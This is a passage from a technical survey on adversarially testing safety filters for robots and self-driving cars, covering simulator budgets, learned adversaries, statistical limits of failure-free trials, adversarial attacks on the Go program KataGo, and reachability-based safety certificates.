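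5. If the adversary finds no failure within a set number of attempts, the starting point moves back anyway. After five such moves in a row, the algorithm rejects the example as a product of the cheap simulator.

The method helps for the same reason that settling one push at a time helps in the six-push example. The adversary first learns the last few disturbances, then has only a few more to learn each time the start moves back.

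Koren and colleagues tested the method on a car with no safety filter approaching a pedestrian crossing. In each case, the low-compute simulator differed from the high-compute one in a different way. The table gives the number of simulator steps until the first failure.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, direct search | Expensive steps, backward algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
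| Time steps five times longer | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 |
| Much simpler perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 |

The backward algorithm needed between 4.7 and 44.1 per cent as many steps in the detailed simulator as a direct search did. These percentages leave out its steps in the simpler simulator. If those steps took as long as the detailed ones, the method would save time only in the last row. In the third row, it saves time only if a step in the simpler simulator takes less than 23 per cent as long as one in the detailed simulator, which is a reasonable assumption. In a trial with NVIDIA's DriveSim, the algorithm found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, the 44,800 steps of a direct search in the first row would take about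 110 hours.

Reusing the adversary trained in the faster simulator, instead of starting with a new one, further reduced the steps needed in the slower simulator, to 6.1 per cent of the number for a direct search in the second and third rows. However, Koren and colleagues mention several other cases, not included in the percentages, in which this version found no failure, possibly because the adversary had stopped exploring. The tables also give only one step count for each method, so it is unclear how much the savings vary between random seeds.

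A search that begins in a low-compute simulator is also biased towards failures that occur in that simulator. Koren and colleagues hope that most real failures also occur there, but warn that some may have no close counterpart. More recent evidence suggests that this is a serious problem. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran the same 592 scenarios in low-compute and high-compute simulators for two automated driving systems. The low-compute simulators detected at most about a quarter of the failures found in the high-compute ones.

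SimFusion addresses this by training a classifier to predict whether the faster and slower simulators will agree. An evolutionary search proposes scenarios, and only those likely to produce disagreement are run in the slower one. This reduced runs in the slower simulator by 31 per cent and found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using that simulator alone. It still missed some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator and reran them in the slower one, 20 per cent failed for one driving system and 16 per cent for the other.

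### What a budget report has to count

A fair report gives the strength limits first: the cap on each step, any cap or penalty on total effort, the measure of effort, the length of an episode and the range of starting states. The cost per failure is then

$$\frac{\text{set-up} + \text{tuning} + \text{all training runs} + \text{test episodes} + \text{confirmation}}{\text{number of confirmed failures}}.$$

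The training total includes steps in every simulator and any steps the filter runs internally to reach a decision. It also includes runs that found nothing. Suppose a method succeeds in five of ten runs after 100 simulations each, and uses its full budget of 1,500 in each of the other five. The successful runs average 100 simulations, but all ten runs together use 8,000, or 1,600 per success.

Tuning is the easiest effort to overlook because much of it is human work. For one tool in the 2026 ARCH competition, the developers studied how the model worked and then wrote a separate search objective for each requirement, such as one for a car's speed limit that favours a high throttle and little braking. The number of simulations does not include this effort, although it may have greatly narrowed the search. Success rates are also not directly comparable between tools, because a reinforcement-learning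 tool had 100 simulations per run while two others had up to 1,500.

Counting set-up time can change which method is faster. In the emergency-braking scenario, SimFusion took 44 seconds per failure, excluding the 7.4 hours spent collecting data for its classifier. Sorokin and colleagues report that including this time raises the figure to 62 seconds, but they divide the 7.4 hours among six test campaigns. A tester who runs only one would spend about 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than the 142 seconds needed with the slower simulator alone. Over two or more campaigns, SimFusion is faster, provided that the classifier stays valid. A developer who changes the filter after each round of failures may have to collect the data again.

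## What a test that finds no failure shows

Some tests use up their whole budget without a single confirmed failure. The tester would like to conclude that the filter is safe, but that conclusion rests on four assumptions:

1. The search came close to the most damaging attack.
2. The adversary trained against the filtered controller under test, or suits it equally well.
3. The adversary's inputs covered everything the machine will meet in use.
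4. The test ran enough episodes to catch failures that happen only now and then.

An inequality shows how they fit together. Let $F(\pi)$ again be the probability of failure under disturbance policy $\pi$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the trained adversary. If the admissible inputs cover the real ones, and the simulator and starting states are realistic, then real conditions are just one more policy within $\mathcal D$. The failure rate in use therefore satisfies

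$$F_{\text{real}}\ \le\ \max_\pi F(\pi)\ =\ F(\hat\pi)\ +\ \underbrace{\Big(\max_\pi F(\pi)-F(\hat\pi)\Big)}_{\text{search gap}}.$$

More test episodes improve the estimate of $F(\hat\pi)$ but do not reduce the search gap. That gap is large if training stopped at a mediocre attack or if the adversary trained against a different controller. For the quadruped's critic filter, 1,000 episodes reduced the sampling error to about 3 percentage points, but an adversary trained against another controller beat the one trained against this filter and revealed a search gap of at least 34 points. Training also cannot fix a disturbance set that is too small, because the adversary learns only its policy and the designer prescribes the set, as Seo and Bajcsy point out.

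### A learned adversary against the numerical optimum

To measure the search gap, a tester needs the true worst case, which a computer can find only for small systems. The simulated car of Hsu and colleagues is close to the limit of what can be solved this way. It has five state variables (two position coordinates, speed, heading and steering angle), and the disturbance can shift each variable's rate of change by up to $d_{\max}$. The numerical solution is a grid of about 91 million values.

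The ISAACS method first trains the controller to drive without disturbances, then trains the adversary to attack that fixed controller. It then trains the two together in repeated rounds.

1. The program draws a starting state and picks a disturbance policy from a leaderboard of earlier ones.
2. The current controller drives against it for an episode, and the program stores every transition.
3. The learning algorithm updates the critic and the current disturbance policy at every gradient step, but the controller only at every $\tau$-th step. The adversary thus has time to adapt to each version of the controller.
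4. At intervals, the current controller and adversary join their leaderboards. Every controller plays every adversary, and a leaderboard that is over capacity drops its worst performer.

If adversary $i$ wins a share $m_i$ of its games, the program picks it with probability

$$P_i=\frac{e^{m_i}}{\sum_j e^{m_j}}.$$

Adversaries with win rates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 are chosen with probabilities of 44, 32 and 24 per cent, so older and weaker attacks remain a regular part of training. This discourages the controller from overfitting to one opponent. It is less useful for testing, because the adversaries all come from one training run and are ranked by their average success against past controllers, whereas a best response only has to beat the final controller.

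Hsu and colleagues tested the controllers under increasing disturbance bounds, with 400 random starting states and three training seeds. Controllers trained without disturbances, or with uniformly random ones, quickly became much less safe as the bound grew. The ISAACS controller trained with the largest bound lost the least safety and stayed close to the numerical optimum. The comparison with the optimum is essential because no controller could stay safe from some of the starting states. Hsu and colleagues also take the result as a sign that the learned adversary approximates the worst case. This evidence is indirect, because an adversary can be good enough to train a robust controller and still miss weaknesses that remain after training.

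In a direct check, the learned controller ran from every cell of the grid, once against the numerically computed disturbance and once against the learned adversary. In 12 per cent of the states where it failed against the numerical disturbance, it did not fail against the learned adversary. A tester with only the learned adversary would have passed those states as safe.

How far this undermines a clean result depends on the controller. If a share $b$ of the starting states truly fail, and the adversary misses 12 per cent of them, then the share of apparently safe states that are in fact unsafe is

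$$\frac{0.12\,b}{1-0.88\,b}.$$

This is 1.3 per cent for $b=0.1$ and 11 per cent for $b=0.5$. A clean result from the same adversary is fairly trustworthy for a good controller but much less trustworthy for a poor one.

The 12 per cent figure is for a controller without a filter and an adversary that trained while the controller kept changing. A new adversary trained against the frozen controller might miss fewer states. The figure could also be too low, because the numerical disturbance is the worst case for an optimal controller, not for the learned one. Using the worst disturbance for the learned controller could raise the count of missed states but not lower it.

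Hsu and colleagues then built three filters from the trained networks and attacked each with the numerical disturbance, at a bound of 0.1.

| Filter | When it lets the task action through | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | The learned critic gives a non-negative value | 94% |
| Direct rollout | The car survives a simulated match against the learned adversary | 99% |
| Robust rollout | The simulated car stays safe under every admissible disturbance | 100% |

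The direct-rollout filter's score of 99 per cent over 395 starting states means about four failures. In those cases the learned adversary lost a simulated match that the numerical disturbance could win. If Hsu and colleagues had also used the learned adversary for the test, the simulated matches would have predicted the test results almost exactly, and the filter would probably have scored 100 per cent.

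### Why joint training leaves gaps

Joint training comes with a limited proof of convergence in some cases. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, treat the critic, the controller and the disturbance as three players. The critic's update accounts for how the other two will respond to it, and the disturbance learns faster than the controller by a set factor. They prove that training converges to a local minimax equilibrium if it starts close enough to that equilibrium and the factor is large enough.

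An adversary's training can reach a point where no small change to the disturbance network strengthens the attack, but a very different attack might still do more damage. For example, an adversary that always pushes a robot from the left can get stuck at such a point even if a push from the right would topple the robot at once.

A tournament in the same paper shows this weakness. The task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there while an adversary applied an opposing torque. Wang and colleagues trained controller-adversary pairs with the full method, a version without the critic's special update, and a plain baseline. They played every controller against every adversary for 500 games. The full method's controller won 78.8 per cent of games against its own adversary, 74.6 per cent against the baseline's and 67.4 per cent against the reduced version's. The adversary trained alongside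 this controller was therefore the weakest of the three against it. The 11-point gap with the reduced version's adversary is far too large to be chance, but the 4-point gap with the baseline's could be.

The result depends on the learning algorithm. When Wang and colleagues repeated the tournament with soft actor-critic, the controller won 66.5 per cent of games against its own adversary and 63.3 per cent against the strongest one. None of these pendulum controllers had a safety filter.

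An adversary can also become part of the filter. AdvEx-RL, the method Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani present in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), first trains an adversary that takes over the agent's actions and violates the safety constraints as much as possible. The adversary's critic $Q^{\text{adv}}(s,a)$ estimates how much violation will follow action $a$ in state $s$. The method then trains a safety policy to behave as differently from the adversary as possible while moving towards safer states. At runtime, the filter replaces a task action whenever $Q^{\text{adv}}(s,a)$ reaches a threshold.

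The safety argument assumes that the adversary is optimal and has explored enough. Testers hope for a near-optimal search, but the filter depends on one. If the adversary never discovered some route to failure, its critic assigns that route a low cost and the shield does not intervene. A test with the same adversary would not take that route either, so it would miss the same failures as the filter.

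Rahman and colleagues used other attacks in their test, altering the agent's actions at random or adversarially and changing the dynamics. They averaged the results over 100 episodes and report safety of over 75 per cent, but they measure safety as the share of the maximum episode length that passes before a violation. If the maximum were 100 steps and every episode ended in a violation at step 80, the score would be about 80 per cent even though no episode was free of violations.

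### A perfect score against a predicted push

In simulations by Oh and colleagues, a quadruped stayed safe in all 50 trials with their learned barrier, compared with 38 per cent of trials with a switching filter. They call the barrier a Q-CBF because it evaluates the control action and the push as well as the state.

The perfect score can hide a weakness, because the test used the same disturbance policy to generate pushes that the filter uses at runtime. Suppose the critic values an action at 0.02 if the next push comes from the left and −0.05 if it comes from the right, and the disturbance policy chooses left. The filter computes 0.02 and may let the action through, the test pushes from the left, and the robot stays up. An adversary trained against the finished system of task policy, filter and robot could learn to push from the right.

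Their pendulum test avoided this problem by computing a best response to each filter on a grid. A grid isn't feasible for a 36-dimensional robot, but an adversary can still be tailored to each filter, like the one that exposed the gameplay filter.

The jumping quadruped in *Winning a Won Game*, the later paper by Oh and colleagues, also faced the same disturbance policy that its filter used to predict pushes. It had to clear a 25-centimetre gap and stayed safe in 86.9 per cent of 1,000 episodes. Because the filter predicted each push correctly, the failures must have had a cause other than wrong predictions, such as errors in the critic or starts from which no controller could have succeeded. An adversary that the filter did not predict might have caused more failures.

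### What fifty clean trials rule out

Even if the adversary had been a best response, fifty trials would leave considerable doubt. A controller that fails with probability $p$ completes $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

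For $n=50$, the upper limit is 5.8 per cent. The quadruped's result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of more than one in twenty under the same disturbance policy, and it sets no limit on the rate under other policies. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

A small test can easily miss failures that occur at a low rate. *Winning a Won Game* reports that, in simulated car racing without disturbances, the filtered car collided in 2 per cent of 1,000 races. If Oh and colleagues had run only 50 races, they would have had a 36 per cent chance of seeing no collisions.

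Hardware tests are usually smaller still. Wang and colleagues put their learned policies into a safety filter on a real quadruped, and a person tugged the robot from different angles. In the run they show, the robot withstood 25 seconds of pulls that peaked above 120 newtons, although training had used at most 50 newtons. With a rival policy trained using ISAACS, it fell under a weaker pull. However, the formula gives an upper limit of 95 per cent on the failure rate after a single run without a failure, and a person tugging by hand is not searching for the robot's weakest moment.

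The limit also holds only if the tester fixed the number of trials beforehand and tested the filter once. Suppose a filter fails in 5 per cent of episodes, and a developer makes ten small repairs that have no effect, running fifty trials after each. Each set of trials has a 7.7 per cent chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the ten sets shows none is 55 per cent. The developer should therefore confirm the first failure-free result with new trials before relying on it.

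### The strongest opponent in a pool

Running many different adversaries can narrow the search gap, but even the strongest gives only a lower bound on the possible damage. The touchdown games in *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) show why. Two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a small field and race to cross each other's line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

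Wu and colleagues want a policy that no opponent can exploit. In the symmetric game, where two perfect players would break even, the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is the best average result that any opponent can achieve against it:

$$\text{expl}(\pi)=\sup_{\pi'}J(\pi',\pi).$$

Here $J$ is the opponent's payoff, and the supremum is over every possible opponent. The experiment instead uses the maximum over a pool of policies trained with nine methods, and measures $J$ as the opponent's win rate minus its loss rate. The measured value is therefore a lower bound on the exploitability.

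Rock-paper-scissors shows how loose this bound can be. If the pool contains only rock and scissors, a player who always chooses rock never loses and has a measured exploitability of 0. An opponent who always chooses paper would win every round, so the player's true exploitability is 1.

The policy trained with a safety filter in the loop had a measured exploitability of 0.11, against 0.54 to 0.75 for the eight alternatives. The high values prove that some opponent can beat each alternative by at least that much. The low value is only weak evidence that the policy is hard to exploit, because Wu and colleagues did not train an opponent against the finished policy. The pool of opponents also favours whichever method wins the tournament, because every other method has to face the winner, which itself faces mainly weaker methods. The test was stronger for including opponents without safety filters,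 which could play recklessly.

The same games show that a clean result for a filter with one task policy may not carry over to another. Wu and colleagues gave four of the alternatives the same filter as their own method. In the asymmetric game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, the four had safe rates of 69.1 to 76.6 per cent, while their own policy, which had trained with the filter, reached 87.9 per cent. An exact filter would have protected all five from any safe start. In the symmetric game the gap almost disappeared, with 84.3 to 91.5 per cent for the four and 90.0 per cent for their own method.

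A human opponent then played the asymmetric game against the real robot. The filtered robot was safe in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. Three failures in twenty trials are compatible with a failure rate between 3 and 38 per cent. However, the human moved in ways that the robot had not encountered in training, which a pool of simulated opponents cannot do.

One of the unfiltered alternatives violated no safety constraints as defender in these trials because it moved passively across the field, and it never stopped the human from scoring. As attacker, the same method violated a safety constraint in all ten trials. A tester who saw only the ten defending trials would have found no violations by an unsafe controller, so it helps to report how closely the adversary engaged the system as well as how often the system failed.

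### Ways to strengthen a weak search

One training run can get stuck, so the simplest remedy is to run several and keep the strongest adversary. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a paper on games with thousands of agents, trains three opponents with different starting points and methods for 50,000 episodes each. It still describes the result as a lower bound on exploitability.

Using different search methods can help more than rerunning one method with different random seeds, because different methods tend to fail in different places. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) compared two search methods on a simplified form of two-player poker, using strategies simple enough that the exact worst-case loss is known. The table shows how much of that loss each method found.

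| Strategy under attack | Learned best response | Hand-designed local search |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 69% | 99.1% |
| Random moves | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of the loss for one strategy, but for every strategy the better of the two found at least 98.9 per cent. The local search did well against the player who always calls because its built-in assumption about the opponent happens to match that strategy. Someone testing a safety filter could combine a reinforcement-learning adversary with a cross-entropy search and a set of constant pushes.

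Adversaries borrowed from other controllers are easier to add, and they did more damage than the controller's own adversary in both the MAGICS tournament and the quadruped test.

A test that finds no failure does not show whether the search could have found one in that filter. One way to check is to plant a fault, such as making a pendulum filter command half the torque on the left, and count how often training finds it. If four out of five runs find it, the probability that three runs on the original filter would all miss an equally difficult fault is about $0.2^3$, or 0.8 per cent. The search could still miss a harder fault, and five runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

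A tester should also train fresh adversaries after every repair, as the ship-avoidance tests showed. The board game Go provides more extensive evidence. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human but misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones. After training on examples of this weakness, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary's win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent. This extra training took 8 per cent of the computing power used for the repair.

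Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of alternating attack and repair. The final program usually beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, but a new adversary won 81 per cent of games against it after training with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the program. The adversary from the last round beat three intermediate versions that had seemed more robust than the others because their own adversaries did poorly. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

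The new adversary's starting point also matters. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring-shaped group, and many came from further training of an adversary that already used it. One adversary that started from an earlier stage of training found an entirely different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and cannot legally recapture. Go has no safety filter or disturbance set, and failure means losing a game rather than colliding. But the experiments show that a system can defeat every known adversary and still be easy to beat.

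### Checks that cover every disturbance

These remedies all strengthen the search, but some checks need no search. For example, the robust rollout filter of Hsu and colleagues computes a set that contains every state the car could reach under any admissible disturbance, then checks that this set does not overlap the failure set.

The filter first simulates the car without disturbances, with the task action for one step and the learned fallback policy for the rest. It then designs a simple tracking controller that steers the car back towards this planned path whenever a disturbance pushes it off. Let $R_k$ be the set of all possible deviations from the path after $k$ steps. It grows by the rule

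$$R_{k+1}=A_kR_k\ \oplus\ B_k\mathcal D\ \oplus\ E_k,$$

where $\oplus$ adds every member of one set to every member of the other. The matrix $A_k$ describes how a deviation carries over to the next step under the tracking controller, and $B_k$ how a disturbance adds to it. $E_k$ bounds the error from treating the car's motion as linear.

A one-dimensional example shows why the tracking controller is needed. A sideways disturbance of 0.1 metres per second can move the car 0.01 metres in each 0.1-second step. Without correction, the car can deviate by 0.5 metres after 50 steps, which is the full gap between the side of a centred car and the edge of the road. If tracking removes a fifth of the deviation at each step, the deviation never exceeds 0.05 metres, since $0.8\times0.05+0.01=0.05$.

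In this calculation, the learned controller only suggests a path. A poor controller makes the filter intervene more often than necessary, but the check remains valid. The calculation doesn't use the learned adversary, so failures the adversary misses cannot make an unsafe action pass the check. Hsu and colleagues prove that a successful check protects the car for one step more than the planning horizon, which is 51 steps, or 5.1 seconds, in their experiment. Each new successful check renews the guarantee, which can last indefinitely if every plan ends in a region where a known controller can keep the car safe for ever.

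The guarantee has practical limits. The filter needs the derivatives of the dynamics, which a black-box simulator may not provide. It also intervened more often than the direct-rollout filter. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues enlarged the disturbance bound by 5 per cent to allow for linearisation error, so the proof applies only if that margin was large enough to cover the error.

Another option is to certify the finished filter once, before deployment. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a learned filter that takes the form of a quadratic program and protects a system with linear dynamics $x_1=Ax_0+Bu_0$. The safe set is a region with flat sides, $\{x: Gx\le c\}$. The certificate comes from solving an optimisation problem over every starting state in this region and every action the task policy might propose. If the problem's optimal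 value $z^*$ is not negative, the next state always lies in the region, and therefore so do all later states.

The problem is hard to solve exactly, so the method computes a lower bound $z_{\text{SDP}}\le z^*$ by solving an easier problem. A bound of zero or more proves that the filter is safe for the given linear model. A negative bound is inconclusive because $z^*$ may still be positive. A trained adversary can then search for a violation.
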